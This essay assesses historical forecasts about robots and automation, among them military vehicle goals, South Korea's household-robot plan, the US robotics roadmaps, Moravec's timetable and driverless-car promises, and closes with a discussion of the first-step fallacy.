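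Congress had set a target rather than made a forecast. *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST, offered something closer to a forecast. It drew on the lessons of Demo III, an experimental Army vehicle of around 2000, and estimated that "intelligent on-road driving capability" would take new sensors and another fifteen years of work at the current level of effort. On that estimate, engineers would have needed all the time Congress had allowed just to make a vehicle drive well on roads. Remote control could have avoided the problem, but the Army would still have had to design, test and buy thousands of vehicles. The agency DARPA later held races to speed up work on driverless vehicles, but these produced demonstrations, not the fleet Congress had asked for.

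### A robot in every Korean home

In the mid-2000s, South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication planned to put a robot in every household. The Kurzweil Library's *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006), a summary of a New York Times article, gives a target date between 2015 and 2020. A news agency report three months later, *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006), gives only 2020.

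According to We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*, the minister, Chin Dae-je, expected the robots to cost $1,000 to $2,000 because they would download most of their software over the country's fast broadband network instead of storing it. The robots would move around on wheels, clean rooms, keep watch over the home and read books to children. Engadget's *Korea to test 1,000 remote-controlled domestic robots* describes a planned trial in households and kindergartens.

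In the target year, the South Korean government was working on a much smaller scale. Moon (2020), in *Government Supports Distribution of 1,500 Robots for Manufacturing and Service Industries*, reports that the 1,500 robots planned for 2020 were for factories and four service sectors, including caregiving. Joo (2021), in *217 Billion KRW Invested in Robot R&D This Year*, puts the following year's figure at just over 1,700, in a country with more than 20 million households. Each plan covers only one year's subsidies and gives little indication of what families had bought for themselves, but a government near its goal would be unlikely to plan for fewer than 2,000 robots a year.

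The goal of a robot in every household was missed even if "every household" is read leniently. The ministry's great success had been broadband, which had reached 72% of households. If 72% is enough and a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a robot, the goal would have required robot vacuums in about 15 million homes. They were popular by 2020, but far fewer homes had one.

The ministry was right about part of the plan. Families did get cheap connected devices that download their software, read stories aloud and let people check on their homes, but these were phones, tablets and smart speakers rather than mobile robots. Families did not get a machine that does several kinds of housework.

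### The American roadmaps

The US robotics roadmap of 2009 is more useful for scoring because it has many separate goals, set for five, ten and fifteen years ahead. Henrik Christensen, then a roboticist at Georgia Tech, led the work and describes its origins in *Formulation of a U.S. National Strategy for Robotics* (Christensen, 2012). It began at a lunch in 2007, when senior researchers agreed that the country had no coordinated strategy. They held four workshops with about 30 invited people each. At each one, the participants listed what would make the industry grow, what stood in the way and what research would remove the obstacles, and then set the targets.

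Christensen says openly that linking research to growth was "essential to convince others" that money for research could help business directly. The roadmap's overview, reproduced in This May Interest You (2011), describes US investment outside defence as "practically non-existent". People asking for money have reason to make the goals exciting but also to make them sound achievable, so it is not obvious which way this biases the dates.

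The table lists six goals, each assessed at the stage specified for it. The two due in 2014 come from Robotics Introduction's *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly* (2011), a blog copy that must be of the roadmap's 2009 edition, since the next edition appeared in 2013. The other four come from the 2013 edition, Georgia Tech's *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics*. SurgRob's *US updates its Robotics Roadmap* (2013) quotes the surgery goal.

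| Goal | Due | Stage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a robot for basic assembly of a new product "in under 24 hours" | 2014 | Demonstration | Probably reached |
| Drive in "any modern town or city" with clearly lit and marked roads, about as safely as a person | 2014 | Demonstration | Missed |
| Simple hands capable of "robust whole-hand grasp acquisition" | 2018 | Demonstration | Reached |
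| "Broad implementation" of adaptable software limits that keep factory robots in a safe zone | 2018 | Use | Probably reached |
| Surgical robots that give the surgeon the "full suite" of physical feedback | 2018 | Demonstration | Missed |
| Hands with "ten or more independent joints" capable of "limited dexterous manipulation" | 2023 | Demonstration | Reached in 2019 |

The assembly goal is easier than it looks, because it covers only "basic" operations and applies after the arm, tools and part-handling equipment have been chosen. In 2012 Rethink Robotics, another company that Brooks co-founded, announced a $22,000 robot that workers could teach by moving its arms. Setting up such a robot for a simple job within a day was realistic, although "basic assembly" could also mean work that was too hard for the robot.

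Two later figures on assembly do not settle whether anyone met the roadmap's fifteen-year goal of one hour, due in 2024, and the roadmap has no test that would. Robotiq's *From blank floor space to a running robotic cell in 90 days* is a robot supplier's plan for getting a single robot workstation running, but its 90 days include designing the workstation, which the roadmap left out. NIST states that programming a robot for a new task often takes ten times as long as doing the task by hand, but for a two-minute task that is only twenty minutes.

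The driving goal was clearly missed. Two years after the deadline, *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura and colleagues, 2016) reported that a car could drive itself for 1.5 million miles, but only with detailed maps and not reliably in bad weather. These limits meant it could not drive in "any modern town or city", as the goal required. The fifteen-year goal, driving in any environment where people can drive, came due in 2024 and was also missed.

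Yet in the same year, UC San Diego, where Christensen had moved, announced that progress in self-driving cars had far outpaced the predictions in the 2013 edition. The 2013 text doesn't support this. It repeated the goal of driving in any modern town within five years and added that the cars would beat human drivers at parallel parking and getting through construction zones. By 2016 the field had plenty of new money and attention, and people seem to have compared this with what they remembered of the roadmap instead of checking the text.

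Progress on robot hands came closer to the roadmap's goal. The UC San Diego announcement compared the grasp of the best robots to that of a one-year-old, who can pick up most small objects. By 2018 several companies had shown simple grippers that picked many kinds of goods out of bins. In 2019 OpenAI used a human-like hand with more than twenty joints to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. It managed the hardest scrambles only about one time in five, but the goal was only "limited" dexterity. These results did not put dexterous hands to work in factories, but the roadmap had not forecast that until 2028.

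Software limits on a robot's movements can replace some of the fences around it. All the large manufacturers sold them by 2018, and Christensen and colleagues had reported in 2016 that sales of robots designed to work beside people were growing by 50% a year. Whether that amounts to "broad" use depends on how the word is defined. The surgical goal was missed because it specified "full". One company's surgical robot gave surgeons some sense of force in 2017, but fingers also feel things other than force.

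Four of the six goals were met, but the roadmap has dozens, so this is not its overall success rate. Wording explains much of the difference between the goals that passed and the two that failed. Those that passed contain words such as "basic", "simple" and "limited", while the two that failed contain "any" and "full".

It is also unclear how seriously the contributors took the dates. The 2013 edition includes an after-school robotics program in every public secondary school by 2018, and factories that use half as much energy for the same process by 2023 as in 2010. The contributors said their larger vision would take fifteen years "with appropriate investments", so anyone can blame a miss on a lack of funding. A federal program that grew out of the roadmap did spend over $150 million on more than 200 projects by 2016.

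### Dates that move with the calendar

The assembly goals did not change between the two editions. The 2009 edition set targets of 24 hours within five years, a single shift within ten and one hour within fifteen. In 2013, Georgia Tech and its partners printed the same targets with the same horizons, which moved the first deadline from 2014 to 2018. The 24-hour goal should have been one year away in 2013 if engineers were on schedule, or gone from the list if they had already reached it.

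The roadmaps' boldest claim, that robots will become as common as computers, has also slipped. Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009) said robots had the potential to become as common in daily life as computers within a decade. The organisation's page for the study, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2009), was more cautious and gave robots "the next decade or two" to affect daily life as much as the internet had. In 2013, according to domain-b's *Robots to spur economy, improve quality of life, keep responders safe* (2013), Christensen expected robots to be as ubiquitous as computer technology over the next 15 years. Computing Community Consortium (2024) again predicted this within the next decade. Between 2009 and 2024, the date therefore slipped by fifteen years, from 2019 to 2034.

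In 2009 the roadmap warned that the United States could fall behind other countries, and that warning has proved more accurate than what the roadmap promised. The United States ranked fourth in the world in its use of industrial robots at the time and tenth by 2024, when China was buying more than half of all robots sold.

### Simon and Moravec

Individual researchers also made roadmap-like forecasts without holding workshops. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do".

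Simon's deadline for machines that could do "any work" was 1985. It has now been 61 years since his forecast, more than three times as long as he allowed, and although AI can do a great deal of mental work, no robot can do a plumber's job or a nurse's. The forecast is harder to excuse because it included physical work, which Simon knew was difficult. In a 1960 essay, he had listed the flexible use of hands, senses and legs among the advantages that people still had over machines.

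Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University gave a more detailed timetable in his book *Robot* (1999). He expected general-purpose robots to arrive in generations, each with about thirty times as much computing power as the last:

- By 2010, robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard would move around, recognise things and handle them well enough to do many different jobs.
- By 2020, robots at the level of a mouse would learn from their own successes and failures.
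- By 2030, robots at the level of a monkey would rehearse actions in a simulated world before trying them.
- By 2040, robots would reason like people.

The first date was wrong if it meant a product that businesses and families would buy, though it was closer for a demonstration. In 2010 Willow Garage began selling laboratories the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms that cost about $400,000. Researchers at Berkeley had just programmed one to fold towels it had never seen before, which took about 25 minutes per towel.

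Moravec thought the 2010 generation of robots would need about 3,000 million instructions per second. Ordinary desktop processors passed that speed several years early, so computing power did not delay the robots. He had derived his robot forecast from his hardware forecast, yet it was too optimistic even though the hardware forecast was too pessimistic.

Moravec also got the order wrong, because he expected engineers to reproduce abilities in the order they evolved. By 2020 some robots had learned skills by trial and error in simulation, which combines abilities from his second and third generations, but there was still no commercial first-generation robot. By 2026 software was solving hard mathematical problems, a skill he had assigned to the generation of 2040. The mistake is surprising because Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find handling objects hard but find some things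 that are difficult for people easy, is named after him.

### What Pew's experts expected of 2025

Between November 2013 and January 2014, the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Aaron Smith and Janna Anderson report in *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) that 48% of the 1,896 respondents expected this and 52% did not. Pew calls this a canvass because it invited people it knew of and let others join, so the percentages don't represent experts in general.

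The 52% were probably right. US unemployment was 6.7% during the canvass and stayed below 5% throughout 2025, and employers had added about 20 million jobs by then. No statistic counts the jobs that robots and AI created or displaced, so this doesn't strictly resolve the question, but net losses large enough to worry the respondents should have shown up in these figures.

A forecaster can be right about jobs but wrong about robots. Some of the 52% thought technology would always create enough new work, while others thought it wouldn't advance enough in a decade to matter. Someone who expected robots everywhere and new jobs to replace the old ones gets the same score as someone who expected hardly any robots.

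Respondents on both sides largely agreed that AI and robots would spread through daily life by 2025, including health care, transport, customer service and home maintenance. They were right about software, such as in customer service, but mostly wrong about home maintenance, where vacuuming was the main exception. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, predicted that teenagers would no longer be delivering pizza and that machines would review X-rays, with people called in only when the machines disagreed. Both forecasts were too early, though AI was reading X-rays in many hospitals by 2025.

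### Is robotics worse than technology in general?

The combat vehicles, the Korean robots, Simon's machines and Moravec's first generation were all late. If forecasters were equally likely to miss in either direction, all four would be late only one time in sixteen. But these forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so a fair comparison has to use studies that collected technology forecasts and then judged them all.

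The oldest well-known study is Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). It assesses 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. The panel rated about 80% of those on computers and communications as correct, far more than in any of the other eight fields. Robots were not a separate field, but the list included more mechanised housekeeping, which a generous panellist could have judged correct because of dishwashers alone.

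Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the consulting firm now called BryceTech worked with a much broader collection of forecasts. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they counted a statement only if it named a technology, an event and a time frame. They would count a forecast that driverless ground vehicles would do a defined military supply task by a given year, but not the statement "Robotics will become more important."

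Fye et al. (2013) tested nine characteristics of technology forecasts and found that only two, time horizon and method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate than those with longer ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

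One of the nine characteristics was the field of technology, which suggests that robotics forecasts are no less accurate than others, but the test may have been too weak to tell. If, for example, 30 out of 300 forecasts were about robots, and 30% of those came true compared with 40% of the rest, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about one time in five.

The most favourable results come from military forecasts. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed books and articles from the 1990s that described the weapons of 2020, including unmanned systems, and rated their overall accuracy as "quite high". A newer summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), put it at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. Kott explains in War on the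 Rocks that they chose a long horizon because a major weapon can take two decades to develop, after ten or more years of basic science.

The 76% is surprising because Fye found that accuracy falls as the horizon grows, yet these forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead and did much better than Kahn and Wiener's, which looked up to 33 years ahead. Military writers may be better informed, and armies buy some of what their planners predict. The forecasts were probably also easier. The 1990s writer who expected more unmanned aircraft by 2020 was right, while Congress, which set an exact fraction and year, was wrong. Kott and his co-author also found large differences between forecasts about gathering and processing information and those about other technologies. Robots depend on both, so there is no good reason to apply the 76% to them.

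Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it reveals little about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and precise ones can be hard to check decades later. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Some didn't try very hard to be accurate, because they wanted to entertain readers or raise money. Without a measure of how hard the forecasts were, a high score may only mean that someone predicted obvious things.

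The studies are hard to compare mainly because they define success differently. Fye found that experts' forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at getting the date right. Bezos's guess about delivery drones would count as a success only if lateness were ignored. A strict rule on dates probably lowers the scores of robot forecasts more than most, since so many of the machines do arrive, but years late.

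Comparing Albright's "fewer than half", Kott and Perconti's 76% and the four robot failures therefore can't show that robotics is the hardest field to predict. The studies do support the narrower claim that forecasts for distant dates are less reliable than forecasts for near ones, and two of the three found that accuracy depends on the kind of technology. To test whether robots are harder to predict than, say, batteries or vaccines, one panel would have to apply the same rule to forecasts about each technology over the same horizons, without knowing who had made them.

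## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best documented case of predicting what robots will do, because companies publicly announced their target dates and California requires operators to report what happens on its roads. Forecasters underestimated the cars at first and then overestimated them.

### The left turn

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tried to work out which jobs computers would leave to people. One of their examples was a delivery driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to pick out cars, traffic lights and perhaps a police officer from a background of shopfronts and trees, and judge which matter. People do this without being able to explain how, so Levy and Murnane thought programmers would struggle to write down the rules.

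That year's evidence supported their view. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along 142 miles of desert track. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The one that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles.

In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. DARPA held the third race in November 2007 at a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to drive about 60 miles among human drivers and one another while obeying traffic law. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. One qualifying test included turning left across a stream of oncoming cars, so only three years after Levy and Murnane's book came out, machines were doing what it had described.

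But in these demonstrations, professionals drove the other cars, and DARPA kept pedestrians and traffic lights off the course. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, with a trained driver behind the wheel ready to take over. The New York Times reported at the time that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away. Those predictions were about right, since Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix ten years later, in October 2020.

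People often cite the left turn as a forecast that underestimated computers, but Levy and Murnane gave no date. If they meant that computers would not drive in traffic within ten years, demonstrations proved them wrong, though they were right about deployment, which took 16 years. Their reasoning has held up less well than their conclusion because they assumed that someone would have to write a driver's knowledge as rules. Engineers instead trained much of the software on examples and gave the cars laser sensors and detailed maps.

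### Promises from 2012 to 2019

After Google's announcement, companies began naming dates of their own. The table lists some of the best-known promises.

| Who and when | What they promised | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | Missed: Nissan's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| BMW, July 2016 | A fully automated car in series production | 2021 | Missed: its new electric flagship needed an attentive driver |
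| Ford, August 2016 | Taxis without a steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers and within mapped areas | 2021 | Missed: Ford never opened such a service |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars for most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed: people drove nearly all of them |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A taxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed: its subsidiary Cruise opened a small one in 2022 |
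| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Far short: about 1,500 Jaguars by May 2025 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | A million driverless taxis, mostly customers' own cars | End of 2020 | Missed: there were none |

Strictly speaking, Waymo's promise can't fail, because "up to 20,000" includes any smaller number. The other seven promises were too optimistic, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a list of famous promises. Brooks has a better sample, a 2017 snapshot of 20 predictions by senior executives, most of which were not yet due. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as met, even late.

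All 18 of the executives' forecasts missed. That is a terrible record, but the forecasts were not independent, because the executives were reading the same news and hiring from the same few laboratories. With a correlation of 0.3, the 18 forecasts count for about three independent ones.

The promises also covered different products. A private car has to work wherever its owner wants to go, whereas a taxi company can choose the streets and the weather and send someone to collect a car that gets stuck. General Motors promised a taxi, and Cruise did carry members of the public through San Francisco without a driver about two years after the deadline, though not at scale. Nissan and BMW promised cars for private buyers and are still far from delivering them.

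Tesla keeps moving its dates for driverless private cars. On an investor call in October 2026, the company said that customers' cars would drive without supervision by the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that the usual answer over the past decade had been the end of the following year. Approval for the supervised version has also slipped. In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve it in February, and in December he was hoping for approval that month, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*.

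### Services at the end of 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American competitors. At the end of October it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). When it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities, while *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also cites Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet, which add up to at least 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco.

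The most reliable ride figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. But Brooks notes that Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19 after several safety incidents and began to return them only at the end of July.

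Even one-year forecasts of Waymo's expansion missed in both directions. Waymo began 2026 in five cities. In February it raised $16 billion and said the money would help it add more than 20 cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. Brooks expected it to reach ten US cities in total, which meant adding five. By the end of October it had added ten, less than half of what Waymo had planned and twice what Brooks had expected.

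Brooks also underestimated Tesla. The company began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its planned Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, was years from realistic deployment. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In December Tesla's taxis covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, and the Cybercab was in service in Austin and Dallas.

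He was right to doubt Tesla's dates, though. In 2025 Musk wanted the service to reach six more cities by the end of the year, including Phoenix and Las Vegas, but it reached none of them. A year later Musk still described Las Vegas and Arizona as the next step.

It is hard to tell how much of Tesla's driving is unsupervised. On December 2 the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it didn't make clear whether this included supervised ones. In July, Tesla had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The fleet has more than 1,300 cars, according to a crowd-sourced tracker. If it had 1,300 throughout this period, each car would have needed to average about 56 miles a day to make up the difference. Waymo's cars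 average about 190 miles a day, according to figures in its *Advice, not control* (2026). So all 10 million of Tesla's miles could have been unsupervised, but Tesla has published nothing to confirm that.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, also runs cars without steering wheels. It operates in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026, Brooks described the San Francisco service as still not really available to the public.

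### How remote assistance works

None of these services runs without people. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when one of its cars gets into difficulty.

1. The car's software comes across something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question to a control centre.
2. An agent there looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and a 3D model of what its sensors have detected. The agent can also rewind the recording.
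3. The agent answers the question, for example by marking the closed lane. In the hardest cases the agent can suggest a path for the car to take.
4. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data and either uses or rejects it. The agent doesn't steer.
5. If the car still can't continue, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Some of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

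Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the California data from July to September, about one for every 25 rides or every 200 miles. This suggests that the cars need help much less often than every few miles, which is what people believe, according to Brooks. He wrote in January that companies don't advertise the rate. The true rate could be higher if agents also answer questions while a car is moving, because the figure counts only stops.

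Other people help on the street. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 through an app called Honk for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. Public employees sometimes help too. Axios describes an emergency in which a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way.

Companies differ in how much control they give to remote staff. According to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, Zoox uses a system like Waymo's, while staff at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide drive cars remotely. Tesla's staff also move stuck cars remotely, as Musk told shareholders in December, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A judge scoring a forecast about "driverless" cars should treat remote driving as a bigger problem than remote advice, because a remote driver does the job the machine was supposed to do.

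### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up and the delays added to congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director later told city supervisors the cars had managed well at first. By evening, they were sending more requests than the agents could handle. Cars stopped in intersections while they waited, and some blocked other Waymos. The company suspended the service and brought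 the cars back to its depots in waves.

City officials cited Waymo data showing that its cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during San Francisco's December power outage, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response in a filing to the state regulator. Waymo's representative had described "a small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

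Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that its fleet had since grown too large for them. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo is now giving the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively".

Brooks accepts this account but draws a harsher conclusion. He considers the confirmation request a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying cars at scale, and says the company had too few people to support it. He objects that Waymo now seems to be fixing the problem by removing a safety check. Waymo also promised to train more police officers and firefighters to deal with its cars, which he sees as passing its work on to people who will be busy in any disaster.

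Whether the fix is reckless depends on how often an agent's answer changed what the car was about to do, which Waymo has not published. Removing the check is sensible if agents almost always confirmed the car's plan. But if they corrected it one time in fifty, 7,000 dark signals could mean more than a hundred mistakes.

Brooks's point about staffing is better supported. One agent for every 43 cars is enough only because cars normally get stuck at different times. If a tenth of a 3,000-car fleet needed help at the same time, 70 agents would have 300 requests to handle. An earthquake could be worse, because it might also cut the phone networks that connect the cars to the agents. Waymo apologised at the city hearing. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the company and the city agreed that the service relied too much on emergency workers to move stranded cars.

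### One promise, three readings

In September 2012 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count "on one hand" the years until "ordinary people can experience this". On a generous reading, he meant within five years, by September 2017. He did not say which product he meant, and at least three are plausible.

| Reading | Reached by December 2026? | Actual wait divided by predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
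| A taxi with remote assistance, in some cities | Yes, from October 2020 | 1.6 |
| A car that anyone can buy | No | At least 2.8 |
| A car that needs no human help anywhere | No | At least 2.8 |

The taxi was three years late if service in one city is enough. If "some cities" means three, Waymo reached that number in November 2024, when it opened to everyone in Los Angeles, and the ratio rises to 2.4. Brin was right if rides with a safety driver at the wheel count, because Waymo invited families around Phoenix to use its cars that way in April 2017.

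The second reading could come true soon. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting some customers to buy a Cybercab for their own use, from $29,990 plus $299 a month, and it planned to sell a few in December. The car is not yet on sale to everyone, and Tesla has not finished the software that would let an owner move a stuck one. But Tesla could open sales to everyone while its staff still rescue stuck cars remotely, which would make the second reading true but not the third.

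Strict judges might not accept the taxi either. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale that goes up to level 5. At level 2, where Dow places Tesla's current system for private cars, the driver must supervise. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a person to take over when asked. A level 4 car doesn't need that person within set limits, such as a mapped area, and a level 5 car has no such limits. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

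That seems too strict a verdict on the whole service, since about 24 of every 25 rides in California involve no recorded stop for remote help. But it is a good reason to write "with remote assistance" into the milestone, rather than leave people to argue about what "driverless" means.

### Why the rest took so long

A car that could finish DARPA's 60-mile race had still met almost none of the unusual situations that occur in driving. Suppose a problem comes up once in a million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years, but Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would meet it about four times a week. There are too many such problems for engineers to list in advance.

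Brooks describes an incident from November 2025. A delivery driver outside his house was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out from the truck, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk straight at the car three times to make it back up. It eventually turned around in a way that made him suspect a remote human agent had stepped in. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation immediately.

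Even if a driverless car handles rare events well, proving that it is safe takes hundreds of millions of miles. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has fewer than one per 100 million, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, by the same calculation that required 300 good dishes from a robot cook. Waymo had driven a little over 200 million miles by August 2026, almost 16 years after Google's announcement. At the same confidence level, Tesla's "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles shows only that such incidents happen less often than about once every 127,000 miles, or roughly ten years of ordinary driving.

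Minor collisions are more common than serious ones, so they give useful evidence sooner. In California, Waymo reported 6.0 per million miles from July to September, counting even the slightest contact. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters available.

Regulation probably explains less of the delay than people assume. Arizona and Texas allowed cars without drivers by 2018, but Waymo didn't open in Phoenix until 2020 or in Austin until 2025. If the law had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have spread through those states years earlier. Regulators have more influence over where a service grows once the cars work. California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026, and Tesla runs most of its taxis in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions.

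Cost is still a problem. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though other businesses contributed to that loss. In October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter without a passenger, which works against the expectation that removing the driver would make taxis cheap. Those miles still cost money, because the cars needed remote help at the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter, even though a larger share of the miles were empty.

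Cruise's taxi business closed before the company could solve these problems. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permit three weeks later and accused it of withholding information about the accident. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it closed the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it. Ford had already stopped funding its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 because it thought profitable driverless cars were still a long way off.

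## Why partial progress is mistaken for a finished task

Many forecasts that robots will soon do a task rest on the same chain of reasoning, although few forecasters write it out:

1. A robot has done the task once.
2. What remains is more of the same kind of work.
3. Progress will continue at its present rate.
4. So robots will do the task properly by a certain year.

The date follows only if the first three statements are all true. With driverless cars, six vehicles finished DARPA's 2007 race, but the remaining work was mostly handling rare situations that the race had left out. A forecaster who checked only whether the race had happened would have missed this problem.

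Even steady progress can be a poor guide to when a task will be finished. Brooks gives the example of quantum computers, which could in principle break common encryption by finding the prime factors of very large numbers. In 2001 a group at IBM factored 15, which has four binary digits. By late 2024 the record was 35 binary digits, a gain of 31 in 23 years. The shortest numbers used in commercial encryption have 1,024. Brooks estimates that getting there at this rate could take another 500 years, though his figures imply more than 700. Neither estimate is a reliable basis for planning, because better error correction could speed up progress enormously.

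### The first-step fallacy

Critics of AI use the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that the rest of a task resembles the part already done. The idea goes back to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 1952, he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time.

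Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, explained why many machine translation researchers had felt that a working system was "just around the corner". Their programs had quickly solved a large number of problems, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But the solved problems were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard, so the number solved did not show how much work was left.

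Some machine translation groups wanted to settle for smooth translations that would be about 95% correct. Bar-Hillel thought this was dangerous because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred rough output that offered a human editor several possible translations. People watching a robot have a similar problem, since they notice graceful movement at once but may need to watch for hours to see a typical mistake.

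In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general criticism of AI. He credited Bar-Hillel with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step" and applied it to STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems written in English. STUDENT looked for words such as "times" and "equals" and treated the text between them as variables, so it parsed "the number of times I went to the movies" as "number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Bobrow wrote that his program handled only a restricted subset of English, but he called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, then told readers of *Scientific American* that STUDENT "understands English".

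Dreyfus also shows how people can exaggerate a result as they retell it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and two colleagues described a chess program they had not finished debugging. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could match a master's moves into the middle game. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Dreyfus was still making the argument in 2012, when he wrote that climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the first-step fallacy first among four common errors. She quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing.

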